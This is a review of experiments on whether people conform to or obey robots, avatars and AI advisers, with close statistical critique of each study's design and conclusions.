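Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Conform to Robots*, suspected that earlier robots had failed to sway people because their answers were obviously false. They chose a card game in which nobody can know the answer beforehand. The player hears a word such as "irony", picks the best match from six whimsical drawings, and can then switch before learning which card counts as correct. Thirty people, mostly students and townspeople, played 20 rounds with three snowman-shaped robots 15 cm tall. In six rounds, all three robots picked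 the same plausible card, different from the player's. The 15 players who could see how many votes each card had received conformed 29% of the time, compared with 6% for the 15 who could not. At first, the players who saw the votes conformed about as often as Asch's students had, but many stopped after the robots picked a card that turned out to be wrong. That looks like informational influence, because the players were adjusting how much they deferred to the robots based on the robots' record.

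In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) had 60 British adults judge Asch's original lines, where the right answer is clear, either alone, with three human confederates, or with three Nao robots. Adults made many more errors with the human confederates, and 83% of their wrong answers matched the group's. In a regression on the 12 rounds where the majority was wrong, the presence of human confederates lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 1.64. The estimate for robots was an increase of 0.26, well within the margin of error.

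Vollmer and colleagues then tested 43 children aged seven to nine at a primary school, 21 of them alone and 22 with the robots. The children with robots did worse on the 12 critical rounds (by 0.37 in log-odds) but not on the six where the robots answered correctly, so the novelty of the robots had not simply distracted them. On the critical rounds, 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'. Each round had two wrong lines to choose from, so random slips would have matched about half the time. Vollmer and colleagues did not test children with human confederates, so the experiment cannot show whether robots influence children less than classmates do. An adult had also introduced the robots and treated them as fellow participants, so the children may have been deferring partly to that adult. Vollmer and colleagues accept this but point out that robots outside the laboratory will usually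 have an owner behind them too.

Salomons and colleagues probably found conformity in adults, when the other two teams did not, partly because the right answer in their task was unclear. That can't be the whole explanation, because the New Zealand robots had little effect on ambiguous items either. Those robots may have had less influence because they were repeatedly wrong about the lines, whereas the robots in the card game were right in half of the six test rounds. Native speakers also have little reason to consult a robot about verbs in their own language. But the actors in New Zealand were wrong exactly as often as the robots, and students followed them anyway. Either people exert some extra social pressure that these robots did not, or students assumed that robots see and speak badly. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well their participants thought the robots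 could see.

### Judging character in front of avatars

Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024), in *Moral conformity in a digital world*, applied the design to a question with no agreed answer, whether someone is mainly a good or a bad person. At home, 103 Polish students read 20 short descriptions, such as one of a woman who spanks her child for getting bad grades, and gave a verdict on each person. About two weeks later, they judged the same people aloud, after hearing three confederates contradict their earlier verdict each time. The students changed their verdicts 43% of the time.

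In a second experiment, 138 British students wore virtual-reality headsets and sat with three avatars. The researchers told some of them that students in other rooms controlled the avatars, and told the rest that the avatars were running new algorithms. The avatars' verdicts again always opposed the student's own, but appeared as text on a whiteboard instead of being spoken. The student answered by pressing a trigger. Students changed 28% of their verdicts overall, 30% when told the avatars were human-controlled and 26% when told they were AI. The drop from 43% in the first experiment may have little to do with avatars, since the two experiments also differed in country and in whether students had to answer aloud.

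Some of these changes would have happened without any group. The researchers chose moderately wrong behaviour, which people can easily waver on, and had no control group that simply answered twice. Bocian and colleagues reply that moral judgements are fairly stable, citing correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 between ratings made about a week apart. Even with that stability, 15% to 20% of good-or-bad verdicts would flip on their own if they were evenly split. The AI avatars would then account for perhaps 6 to 11 of the 26 percentage points. Their share could be higher, because verdicts flip less often when most people lean the same way.

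The four-point gap between the two kinds of avatar was not significant (p = 0.14), but this is weak evidence for Bocian and colleagues' conclusion that conformity to them "did not differ". The researchers had planned to test 200 students, but the pandemic stopped them at 138. With about 69 students in each group and the spread they observed, they had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about seven points. They would have missed a true gap of four points roughly seven times in ten, and detecting a gap that small reliably would take around 500 students. Their 95% confidence interval runs from nine points less conformity to AI avatars to one point more, so the data fit equal influence no better than they fit AI avatars changing 21% of verdicts and human-run ones changing 30%. To show equality, researchers would need to state beforehand the largest gap they would ignore, and then find that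 the whole interval lies within that limit.

Bocian and colleagues cite two earlier virtual-reality experiments, one on betting and one on Asch's lines, that also found no difference between human-run and computer-run characters. Those results strengthen the case that both kinds of character have roughly equal influence. However, the students in this experiment saw the same silent figures whether they had been told that people or a computer controlled them, and they may not have thought much about who did.

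### Panels of AI advisers

An AI adviser may well be more accurate than the person it advises, unlike a robot that misjudges lines. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) recruited 260 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site for their main experiment. Each person judged 50 cases of one of three kinds: whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet the partner again. They gave a first answer, read the verdicts and explanations of one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. Each adviser was a simple prediction model that got exactly 35 of the 50 cases (70%) right, and a language model wrote out the reasons for its verdicts. People's first answers were right 64% of the time.

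Three advisers helped more than one in two of the tasks. Average accuracy on income was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on dating was 68% and 64%. Five advisers did not significantly improve on one in any task. Whether the advisers agreed with each other had a much larger effect on how often people followed them. These are the shares of people who switched to the majority's answer in panels of three, among cases where they had first disagreed with it:

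| Task | Panel | Majority right | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| Income | One dissenter | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending | One dissenter | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 68% |
| Dating | One dissenter | 37% | 35% |

Unanimity raised overreliance sharply in all three tasks. A single dissenter cut it by about half, but also reduced reliance on correct advice. In every row, people followed right and wrong majorities at similar rates, so they were hardly telling good advice from bad. They were responding to how much the panel agreed, which was sensible because the advisers were more accurate when they all agreed.

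In panels of five, people who disagreed with a unanimous panel about reoffending switched 67% of the time, compared with 38% when one adviser dissented and 21% when two did. On dating, the figures were 65%, 42% and 28%. On income, people switched 88% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 74% when one adviser dissented, which was not a significant difference, though two dissenters did make one. Less conformity did not always mean better answers. On reoffending, people who had first disagreed with the panel ended up right 67% of the time when it was unanimous and 37% when one adviser dissented.

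However, Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign the dissent at random; they used whatever disagreements arose between the models. These were probably on harder cases, so part of the effect may come from the cases themselves. Dissent probably has some effect of its own, though, since Asch found that planting a single dissenter among his confederates greatly reduced conformity.

Participants reported little pressure from the AI, with average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. One wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it", although others said they felt they had to go along. In a second experiment, Tsuchiya and Baba gave the three advisers faces, names and a conversational tone, and tested 88 new people. These participants switched about as often as those with plain advisers, with no significant difference in any task.

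### What agreement among copies of one model is worth

Suppose five advisers are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent. All five will be right on 16.8% of questions and all five wrong on 0.24%, so when they all agree, they are right 98.6% of the time. If the five are instead copies of one model that always give the same answer, they agree on every question but are still right only 70% of the time, so consulting more than one of them adds no information.

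Most real panels fall somewhere between the two. Suppose that on a fraction *c* of questions all *n* advisers give one shared answer, and on the rest they judge independently. If each adviser has accuracy *p*, then a unanimous answer is right with probability

[*cp* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ] / [*cp* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ + *c*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

If the five advisers share an answer on one question in five, their unanimous answers are right 82% of the time instead of 98.6%. Adding advisers makes a unanimous answer less reliable. Under the same assumptions, it is right 84% of the time with three advisers and 73% with ten. Ten independent advisers would almost never all agree, so when ten do agree, they are most likely repeating a shared answer.

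People are not fully independent either. Eight people who read the same newspaper may share its mistakes, and a participant in Asch's experiment could reasonably suspect the fifth speaker of echoing the first. But people differ in eyesight, schooling and experience, whereas copies of a model have had identical training. Copies can still give different answers, because chatbots generate text partly at random. If ten copies agree, that mostly rules out a fluke in one reply, and if they disagree, the user learns that the model's answer is unstable. Models from different companies are probably less alike, but they are trained on much of the same text, so a second opinion from another company's model may be less independent than it looks.

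The advisers in Tsuchiya and Baba's panels were also related, since they all came from one random forest, a method that builds many models from random samples of the same data. The researchers deliberately picked models that differed from case to case, so the models' agreement had some value as evidence. Five copies of one chatbot could produce an equally impressive consensus with almost no evidence behind it. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that AI systems are easy to replicate, and that anyone could use them to create an "artificial majority" far more easily than with human advisers.

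### AI agents in a group that is forming a convention

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, showed groups of 24 the same abstract shape for 40 rounds. In each round, the members were paired at random, described the shape in one sentence, and then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. People earned more money for higher scores, and they knew that partners might be AI but not how many were. Before any exchange, descriptions by AI agents built on one model were much more alike than the people's.

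The researchers varied the share of agents and measured consensus as the average similarity of the final descriptions, after correcting for each member's personal style. An all-human group reached 0.695. With 3 agents in the group of 24, consensus was 8% higher, and the agents tended to move towards the people's way of describing the shape. Consensus fell to 0.534 when a third of the group were agents, and was still below the all-human level when half were. With 18 agents and 6 people, it recovered to 0.725, but the people had moved towards the agents. The group with 3 agents settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 settled on words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

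Although the people in that last group had converged on the final description, they agreed with it less than people in the group with three agents did. Across the groups, people were less willing to adopt a sentence if they thought an AI had written it, but more willing if it was close to what the rest of the group was saying. Chen and colleagues see this as conformity pressure overcoming a resistance to AI. A simpler explanation is that people were paid more for matching their partners. There was no correct description, so six people among 18 agents had good reason to use the agents' words whatever they thought of them.

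Judging by the participant numbers, the researchers ran only one group for each share of agents, so the dip in the middle could partly reflect one unusual group. When they repeated the one-third condition with a smaller, less capable model, consensus was 0.725 instead of 0.534. They attribute this to the weaker model's inconsistency from round to round, which gave people less to converge on. But this comparison is also between single groups, so it would be unwise to treat any of the percentages as thresholds.

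### An agent that gives way and a robot that argues

Seeing a machine change its mind can also influence people. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had 480 people in Japan chat with an AI persuader about eating more healthily. In three of the four conditions, a second AI agent called Yuu joined as a fellow target of persuasion and began as a sceptic. In one, Yuu was persuaded in the third of five turns. In another, Yuu was persuaded at the same point, but had first made small talk with the participant about exercise, sleep or cleaning. In the remaining one, Yuu made the same small talk but was never persuaded.

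In ratings they gave afterwards, people reported that their own acceptance of the advice jumped in the turn when Yuu was persuaded. Their intentions about eating, on a five-point scale, shifted 0.625 points more when Yuu had made small talk and been persuaded than when it had made small talk and stayed unpersuaded. But neither version in which Yuu was persuaded did significantly better than the persuader alone. The shift was about 0.27 points larger with small talk and about 0.16 points smaller without it. When Yuu stayed unpersuaded, the shift was significantly smaller than with the persuader alone, by 0.36 points. So despite the paper's title, this experiment gives better evidence that a dissenting agent weakens persuasion than that a converted one strengthens it. The researchers also measured only what people said they would like to do, minutes after the conversation.

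González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026), in *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, studied a single robot that argued for a wrong answer. The participants were 22 Swedish students aged about 16, all from one class, whose teacher had helped choose a geometry problem from material they had covered. Each student worked through the problem with a Furhat robot, a talking head with a projected face. One of the two experimenters in the room chose the robot's lines from a script, but the students were told that both were there to watch for technical problems and hand out a questionnaire. The first two parts of the problem went smoothly. In the third, the correct answer was that one angle was twice another, and 21 of the students had stated this relation or named the relevant theorem before the robot objected. The robot said the angle was four times the other. If a student disagreed, it gave up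 to six arguments, including an appeal to how the drawing looked and a true statement that two other angles were equal.

Three students accepted the robot's answer at once, 11 more accepted it after the debate, and eight held out. González-Oliveras and colleagues counted students as persuaded only if they had agreed with the robot before it asked for a final choice and then confirmed it, but some may have agreed just to end the argument. In total, 14 of the 22 students (64%) accepted the robot's answer, but with so few students the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 83%.

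The students debated a single robot, which gave them arguments as well as a contrary answer, so the experiment did not test group pressure. Some trust in the robot was reasonable, because it had just helped them through two parts of the problem, but giving up a theorem they had just cited correctly is harder to justify. Those who held out had rated themselves better at mathematics beforehand and reported using chatbots less than those who changed their minds during the debate. Immediately afterwards, the students who had changed their minds trusted the robot's mathematics more, but their trust had fallen again about ten minutes later, before anyone told them the robot had been wrong. No students argued with a human partner who made the same mistake, so the experiment cannot show whether a classmate would have persuaded more of them or fewer.

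## Experiments that compare the pull of machines with the pull of people

To find out whether a classmate would have swayed the Swedish students more than the robot did, we need experiments that compare human and machine advisers directly. The psychologists Nicholas Hertz and Eva Wiese compared computers, robots and people, and tried to separate the two reasons for yielding. According to a summary by González-Oliveras and colleagues, informational influence was about equally strong from all three, but normative influence was stronger from people.

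Deutsch and Gerard would have predicted that pattern, but it is hard to establish because people also have views about what machines are good at. In *Mixing It Up*, Hertz, Shaw and colleagues (2019) put participants in groups with different proportions of humans and computers. On a social task, people conformed more as the number of humans in the group rose. On an analytical task, the mix made no difference, and people conformed more overall than on the social task. The researchers chose the tasks because people might expect humans to be better at one and computers at the other. So participants may have followed humans on the social task because they thought humans knew more about it, which would be informational influence.

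PsyPost's *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* (2023) describes a similar split. Participants estimated the number of dots in a picture, saw one estimate labelled as an AI's and another labelled as a person's, and then estimated again. Their second estimates moved more towards the AI's. When they instead judged which of two concepts best fitted an ambiguous picture from a card game, they leaned towards the one they thought a person had suggested. To separate the effect of social pressure from that of beliefs about competence, researchers have to make both advisers equally competent and tell participants so.

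### Human and AI clinicians with the same accuracy

In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) compared the pull of human and AI clinicians on 60 American crowd-workers, none with a background in computer science. Playing assistant physicians, the participants decided in each of 52 scenarios whether a patient had appendicitis or sigmoid diverticulitis, an inflammation of the colon, and stated their confidence. They knew one symptom and saw one to three earlier diagnoses, each from a human or an AI clinician. The researchers told them that the symptom and every clinician each pointed to the right disease 66.7% of the time, and that the clinicians had all used independent information. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct decision and another for stating a confidence close to the true probability.

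Since all the clues are equally accurate, the right answer depends only on how many point to each disease, not on who supplied them. A clue that is right two times in three doubles the odds of the disease it points to. If one more clue points to appendicitis than to diverticulitis, the odds of appendicitis are 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. With two more clues the odds are 4 to 1 (80%), and with three more they are 8 to 1 (89%).

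Participants' average confidence in the more likely disease rose with the evidence, from 45% when the evidence was evenly balanced to 80% when the disease's true probability was 89%. But they also went with their own symptom more often when humans supported it (84% of the time) than when AIs did (78%). The gap was wider in the evenly balanced cases, where participants stuck with the symptom 69% of the time when one human agreed with it and two AIs disagreed, and 57% when one AI agreed and two humans disagreed. When two clinicians agreed with the symptom and nobody disagreed, the figure was 89% whether the clinicians were humans or AIs. Zhong and colleagues think confidence was already too near its maximum there for a difference to show.

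To measure how much each source counted, they fitted a model of the participants' stated confidence. Leaving out a small constant for a general lean towards appendicitis, it is

ln(odds of appendicitis) = ln 2 × (*w*₁ × own symptom + *w*₂ × human diagnoses + *w*₃ × AI diagnoses)

Each clue counts as +1 if it points to appendicitis and −1 if it points to diverticulitis. A clue's weight measures, in doublings, how far it shifted people's odds towards the diagnosis it pointed to, so a weight of 1 means the odds doubled. Someone who followed Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, would give all three clues a weight of 1. The participants' average weights were 1.41 for their own symptom, 1.00 for human advice and 0.87 for AI advice.

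Suppose a participant's symptom points to appendicitis, a human clinician agrees and an AI clinician disagrees. The weights add up to 1.41 + 1.00 − 0.87 = 1.54 doublings of the odds, or 2.9 to 1, so her confidence is 74%. If the human and the AI swap sides, the sum is 1.28 and her confidence is 71%. By Bayes' theorem she should be 67% confident in both cases, because the clinicians' opinions cancel out, leaving only the symptom.

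The difference between human and AI advice was statistically significant (p = 0.007) but amounted to only three or four percentage points in this example. Participants' attachment to their own symptom had a larger effect. If two clinicians contradicted it, participants' confidence in it in the model was 40% when both were human and 44% when both were AI, but the correct figure is 33%. The weight on AI advice also varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of about 0.73, more than five times the average gap between the weights on human and AI advice.

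Zhong and colleagues concluded that humans and AIs had similar informational influence, because confidence rose with the evidence about equally steeply for both. The support for this conclusion is weak. Unlike the avatar experiment, theirs included an equivalence test, but they set a generous limit for differences they would treat as negligible. They started with 0.425 standard deviations, a small to medium effect, then doubled it to 0.85 because a difference between two slopes is harder to measure. In their model's units, the 90% confidence interval ran from −0.197 to 0.068, just inside the limits of ±0.204. The test would have failed with the original limit. The doubling is difficult to justify, because a difference doesn't matter less when it is harder to measure. Zhong and colleagues do acknowledge that they have ruled out only a large difference.

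### The human advantage disappears

In the second experiment, 50 participants judged 72 scenarios, each with three human clinicians and one AI clinician, or the reverse. The humans and the AIs now differed in accuracy, and a bar chart in every scenario showed how accurate each source was. The weights fell to 0.72 for the participants' own symptom and 0.30 for both human and AI advice, so participants no longer gave human advice more weight than AI advice.

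Participants paid attention to accuracy. They followed the majority about 75% of the time when its members were more accurate than the lone clinician, and just under a third of the time when they were less accurate. These figures were almost identical for human and AI majorities. But participants made poor use of the advice. In one scenario, three AI clinicians with 65% accuracy diagnosed diverticulitis, while a human clinician and the symptom, each with 55% accuracy, pointed to appendicitis. The probability of diverticulitis was 81%, but someone who weighted the evidence as the average participant did would put it at only 59%. Overall, participants chose the likelier disease 68% of the time when its probability was 56%, and no more often when it was 99%.

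Zhong and colleagues suggest three explanations but tested none of them. Tracking so many percentages may have left people with little attention for who was advising them, or the charts may have made competence more noticeable than identity. Participants in the first experiment also saw the accuracy figure only once, so they may have forgotten it and relied on the labels "human" and "AI" instead.

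The gap between human and AI advice may also have shrunk in proportion to the weights themselves. In the first experiment, AI advice had 13% less weight than human advice. The same discount on a weight of 0.30 would be 0.04, which is smaller than the standard error of either weight. The second experiment therefore shows that the preference for humans isn't large or universal, but a 13% discount could easily have gone unnoticed.

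### Is the extra weight social pressure?

Zhong and colleagues define normative influence as the extra weight people give to one of two equally accurate sources, even with no overt pressure. They therefore take the gap between the weights for human advice (1.00) and AI advice (0.87) as a sign that humans exert more of this influence. That conclusion is doubtful. Human advice received exactly the weight it deserved, so participants were not overvaluing it to please anyone. If anything, they were undervaluing the AI's advice, though even that is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for its weight runs from 0.67 to 1.07. Participants also gave their own symptom much more weight than either kind of advice, although a symptom exerts no social pressure.

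A slight doubt about the AI would be enough to produce the gap. A weight of 0.87 is correct for a clinician who is right 64.6% of the time instead of 66.7%. Participants heard the 66.7% figure only once, at the beginning, and may well have believed it a little less for the AI. They may also have assumed that several AI clinicians were one system, as Zhong and colleagues point out. A second AI diagnosis would then add less than a second human one, and it would be reasonable to discount it, because agreement among copies of one model is weak evidence. Both explanations are informational, meaning that participants gave the AI less weight because they thought its diagnoses were weaker evidence. The first also fits the second experiment, where the screen showed each clinician's accuracy in every scenario and the gap closed.

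Zhong and colleagues could reply that a lifetime of deferring to co-workers makes people favour human advice automatically, even when the co-worker exists only in an invented medical record. That is possible, but their data do not separate this habit from mild scepticism about AI.

The model may also describe people's reasoning badly. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 Americans to judge from photographs whether people were over 21, before and after seeing an AI assistant's opinion. Participants changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted something they had been nearly sure of, and hardly at all when it confirmed what they already leaned towards. After the AI said "over 21", people who had already put the chance above about 62% kept roughly the same estimate. Rules with weights like Zhong and colleagues' predict the largest changes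 for people who are undecided, and a rule of this kind fitted the data worse than two alternatives. If people don't combine evidence as the model assumes, a leftover weight could partly reflect the model's form. Kovach and colleagues studied only AI advice, however, so their results cannot show whether people treat human advice in the same way.

### Signs of pressure that do not depend on accuracy

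Normative influence is easier to recognise in behaviour that only social pressure should change. Mahmoodi and colleagues studied reciprocity, because a partner who has just given way is no more likely to be right. They found that people gave way in return to human partners but not to computers. *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence* reports no reciprocity towards a robot either. Participants relied no more on a robot or a computer that had often given way to them than on one that had not, and if anything slightly less.

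Another sign is a gap between what people say in front of others and what they write down. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, looked for this gap in a study of moral dilemmas with 165 participants in Russia. One group answered aloud on a video call after hearing several of six confederates, who all gave the same answer. Other participants heard a synthetic voice, which they believed was an autonomous AI system, give an answer either alone or with a sentence or two of justification. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the answers participants heard contradicted the typical answer in a control group. After speaking, everyone also recorded an answer on an individual form.

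In the group with human confederates, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones. The figure was 2.6% with the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% with the AI that gave none. This is strong evidence that people are much more likely to hide their own judgement in front of other people than in front of a machine. One participant in the AI condition explained the difference in an interview: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

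The experiment compared six people with one AI, though, so the difference could be partly due to the number of voices. Six AI voices might have produced more public agreement than one did, though probably not much more if nobody fears an AI's judgement. The participants who agreed with the AI in writing also may not have changed their minds. Venerina and colleagues think that those who heard its reasons had "genuinely updated their moral judgements", but they may have just written down what they had said moments before.

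AI agents may still have normative influence under some conditions. Tsuchiya and Baba cite recent work in which several chatbot personas that shared participants' identities encouraged them to donate, apparently through a sense of belonging. If so, people may have felt no social pressure from earlier machines because they did not see the machines as members of any group they cared about.

### Wrong AI advice on tasks people can do alone

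In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson (2025) argue that an ordinary AI recommendation can exert normative pressure too. In four studies, 1,445 crd-workers sorted images into categories, a task simple enough for them to do perfectly without help, but many followed wrong AI recommendations. An earlier conference version, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (2023), reported three studies with 1,085 workers, who followed the wrong advice on between 8.8% and 26.5% of tasks, depending on the study. Those rates are lower than the 36.8% in Asch's experiments, which used a group of confederates to create the pressure.

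These errors are clear cases of overreliance, because the workers could see the right answer for themselves. It is hard to defend them as occasional failures of a sensible policy of following the AI. The workers were also more likely to follow wrong recommendations from an algorithm than identical ones from humans. The project's first report, *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?* (2020), had already found AI advice strongly persuasive, even compared with advice that seemed to come from a crowd. This preference for AI advice is the opposite of the one in Zhong and colleagues' first experiment.

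Liel and Zalmanson think people treat algorithms as legitimate authorities at work, and so feel some pressure to go along with them. In their analysis, workers' reported discomfort at disagreeing with the AI statistically accounted for part of the overreliance.

Discomfort is an ambiguous measure, however. A worker may be uneasy because she doesn't want to defy the system, or because she suspects that the AI has noticed something she missed, and only the first is normative influence. The researchers measured discomfort but didn't vary it experimentally, so other differences between workers might also explain why the uneasy ones conformed more. A crowd-worker might also worry that disagreeing with a recommendation supplied by her employer would look like bad work and put her pay at risk. That would be normative influence, but it would come from the employer rather than the AI.

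Workers conformed less when they thought their decisions would have large real-world effects. If they had believed that the AI was more accurate than they were, higher stakes should have made them rely on it at least as much. This suggests that many of them knew, or could have known with a little effort, that the AI was wrong. But it doesn't show that they had been yielding to pressure, because a worker who accepts recommendations to save effort would also look harder when a mistake could hurt someone.

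### Why the two studies may disagree

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the conflict. People associate sorting images with computers and diagnosing patients with doctors, and the dot-counting experiment suggests that they lean towards machines on objective visual tasks. Zhong and colleagues' human advisers were also clinicians, who have professional standing that an anonymous crowd mostly lacks. Someone who ranks a doctor above an AI, and an AI above a crowd of strangers, would fit both sets of results.

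The AI label could also have affected participants differently in the two studies. Zhong and colleagues told participants that humans and AIs were equally accurate, which removed most of the advantage an AI might get from seeming precise. Liel and Zalmanson's workers saw identical recommendations labelled as coming from either AI or humans, so a belief that AI is good with images would have raised their opinion only of the advice labelled as AI.

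The two teams also measured different things. Zhong and colleagues inferred normative influence from a weight that accuracy could not explain, while Liel and Zalmanson asked people how they felt about disagreeing. Someone could feel awkward about contradicting an AI and still give its advice less weight than a doctor's. People could also prefer human advice for reasons unrelated to pressure. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible, and together they count against any general rule that people yield more to machines or more to people.

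Feelings about an adviser can also have no effect on behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, or received no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic. The chatbots offered more facts and gave reasons for their recommendations more often. But the donations, which had real consequences, did not differ detectably between the three groups.

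### When other people can see who followed the AI

Liel and Zalmanson studied the discomfort of disagreeing with an AI, but workers may also feel uncomfortable when someone sees them agreeing with it. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this by hiring 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, for what looked like an ordinary job. Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "oven". After the worker classified an image, an AI gave its own answer, and if the two differed, the worker could switch or keep the original answer. Workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. They earned $10, and 30% of them, chosen partly on scores from a human resources specialist, would be offered the same job again at twice the pay.

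Almog varied only what the specialist would see. The specialist would see every worker's final accuracy and, for two-thirds of them, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the specialist had instructions to judge who would be most accurate if hired again for the same AI-assisted job.

| | AI use hidden | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
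| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Both groups would have scored 85% if they had switched every time the AI disagreed with them. Workers already rejected too much good advice in private, and they rejected even more with an audience. Those with an audience spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but they were no more accurate and did not get better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Their extra rejections were no better than random ones. When Almog ran a simulation that randomly cancelled 14% of the switches by workers whose AI use was hidden, those workers' gain from the AI fell to 20.4 percentage points, almost exactly the visible group's gain of 20.3 points.

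Workers in the visible group overrode the AI more often because they were adjusting their answers to what they thought an evaluator wanted. This is normative influence in Deutsch and Gerard's sense, but it came from a person and pushed the workers away from the machine. Their higher override rate is therefore not, by itself, evidence that they were exercising more independent judgement.

Almog explains their choice with a rule. If a worker cares only about accuracy, she should switch whenever her confidence in her own answer is below the AI's accuracy, κ. If she expects each point of AI use to hurt her evaluation as much as losing λ points of accuracy, she should switch only when her confidence is below κ − λ. To find out whether workers would impose such a penalty, Almog rehired some of those whose AI use had been visible and had 93 of them score other workers' records. The scorers earned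 more if the colleague they were matched with did well, and giving a worker a high score made a match with that worker more likely. On average, they raised the score by one point for each percentage point of accuracy and lowered it by 0.36 points for each percentage point of AI use.

With κ at 0.85 and λ at 0.36, the cut-off falls to 0.49. A worker who expected to be scored this way would do best to keep her own answer even if she was only 50% sure of it and the AI was right 85% of the time. The actual effect was much smaller than this rule implies, so most workers either expected a milder penalty or did not calculate so strictly.

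The size of the penalty is open to question, because the workers who scored their colleagues had been through the experiment themselves. At the end of the first job, Almog had told them that heavy reliance on AI might worry future employers, which may have led them to penalise it. Some penalty could also be reasonable, because if two workers finish with the same accuracy, the one who switched less often probably gave better first answers.

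The workers mostly feared looking unsure of themselves. Almog let them choose a compliment to appear in their public feedback. Among those whose AI use was hidden, 12% chose "You have confidence in your own judgment", and most preferred to be called hard-working. Among those told that the feedback would also show whether they used AI more or less than average, 26% chose the compliment about confidence. The warning about future employers came just before this choice too, so it may have exaggerated the difference. Telling some workers that the specialist already knew about their strong record on Upwork made no difference, and several said it had only raised the standard they had to meet.

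Career worries cannot be the whole explanation, because Almog had found a similar effect when participants had nothing to gain from making a good impression. In the online experiment in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), 220 participants did a version of the same task and then joined a video call to hear whether they had won a $5 bonus for accuracy. The call lasted a minute or two, and they only had to listen. Half of them knew that the researcher on the call would also compare their use of the AI with the average. That half used the AI 4.5 percentage points less, were 2.7 points less accurate, and were 55% more likely to say they felt uncomfortable about the call.

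## Experiments in which a robot or AI gives orders

Almog's freelancers could keep their own answers because the AI gave them advice, not an order. Advice works by changing what someone believes, but an order can work without doing so. A clerk may refile a cabinet because her manager tells her to, even if she thinks the job is pointless. Informational influence would not explain her obedience. If machines exert as little social pressure as Deutsch and Gerard supposed, people should find a machine's orders fairly easy to refuse.

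But many orders also carry information. Someone who hears "This exit is closed, use the other one" may go to the other door simply because they believe the first is locked. A clear test of obedience therefore needs an order that people would rather refuse and have no reason to think wise.

### Eighty minutes of renaming files

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) gave participants at the University of Manitoba a merely dull task, changing the extensions of image files from .jpg to .png by hand in batches that grew from 10 files to 5,000. The researchers said they needed the data for a machine-learning system, and told participants twice aloud and once in writing that they could stop whenever they liked. When someone tried to stop, an experimenter called Jim urged them on with prods modelled on Milgram's, from "Please continue. We need more data" to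 "The experiment requires that you continue." Jim was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat for half the participants and a Nao robot for the rest. The Nao, the same small humanoid as in the conformity experiments, had a childlike voice, and a hidden operator controlled it.

James Young, one of the researchers, and Cormier report in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) that 86% of participants kept going for the full 80 minutes with the man, compared with 46% with the robot. These percentages match 12 of 14 people and 6 of 13. With groups that small, the 95% confidence intervals are 57% to 98% for the man and 19% to 75% for the robot. The robot probably had less authority, but how much less is uncertain.

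The study had no comparison group that did the task without an experimenter urging them on, and some people might have stayed for 80 minutes anyway to be helpful. The 46% is therefore an upper limit on the share who kept working because of the robot's orders. But many participants clearly wanted to stop. They argued with the robot and proposed compromises. Some said afterwards that they had carried on despite thinking the robot might be broken, which is hard to defend as trust in its judgement.

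Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, repeated the comparison in Poland and found a narrower gap, with 63% obeying a humanoid robot and 75% a human. An experiment would need about 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. Participants also worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot. The researchers' university, SWPS, reports that participants renamed an average of 224 files under the robot and 355 under the human. Some of that shortfall may come from people who quit early, but people can also resist by staying and working half-heartedly, which a count of who stayed to the end would miss.

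### Who the participants were obeying

Cormier and colleagues noticed that some participants seemed to treat the researcher who had put the robot in the laboratory as the person in charge. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes their warning of a possible "deflection of the authority role from the robot to a person". According to Vice's *A Robot Made Me Do It*, 76% of participants called the robot a legitimate authority, though they struggled to explain why. If people kept trying to quit, the robot said it was telling the lead researcher that they had finished, and several looked nervous or guilty. One pleaded with it not to and apologised for wanting to stop. Some participants had also realised that a person was controlling the robot.

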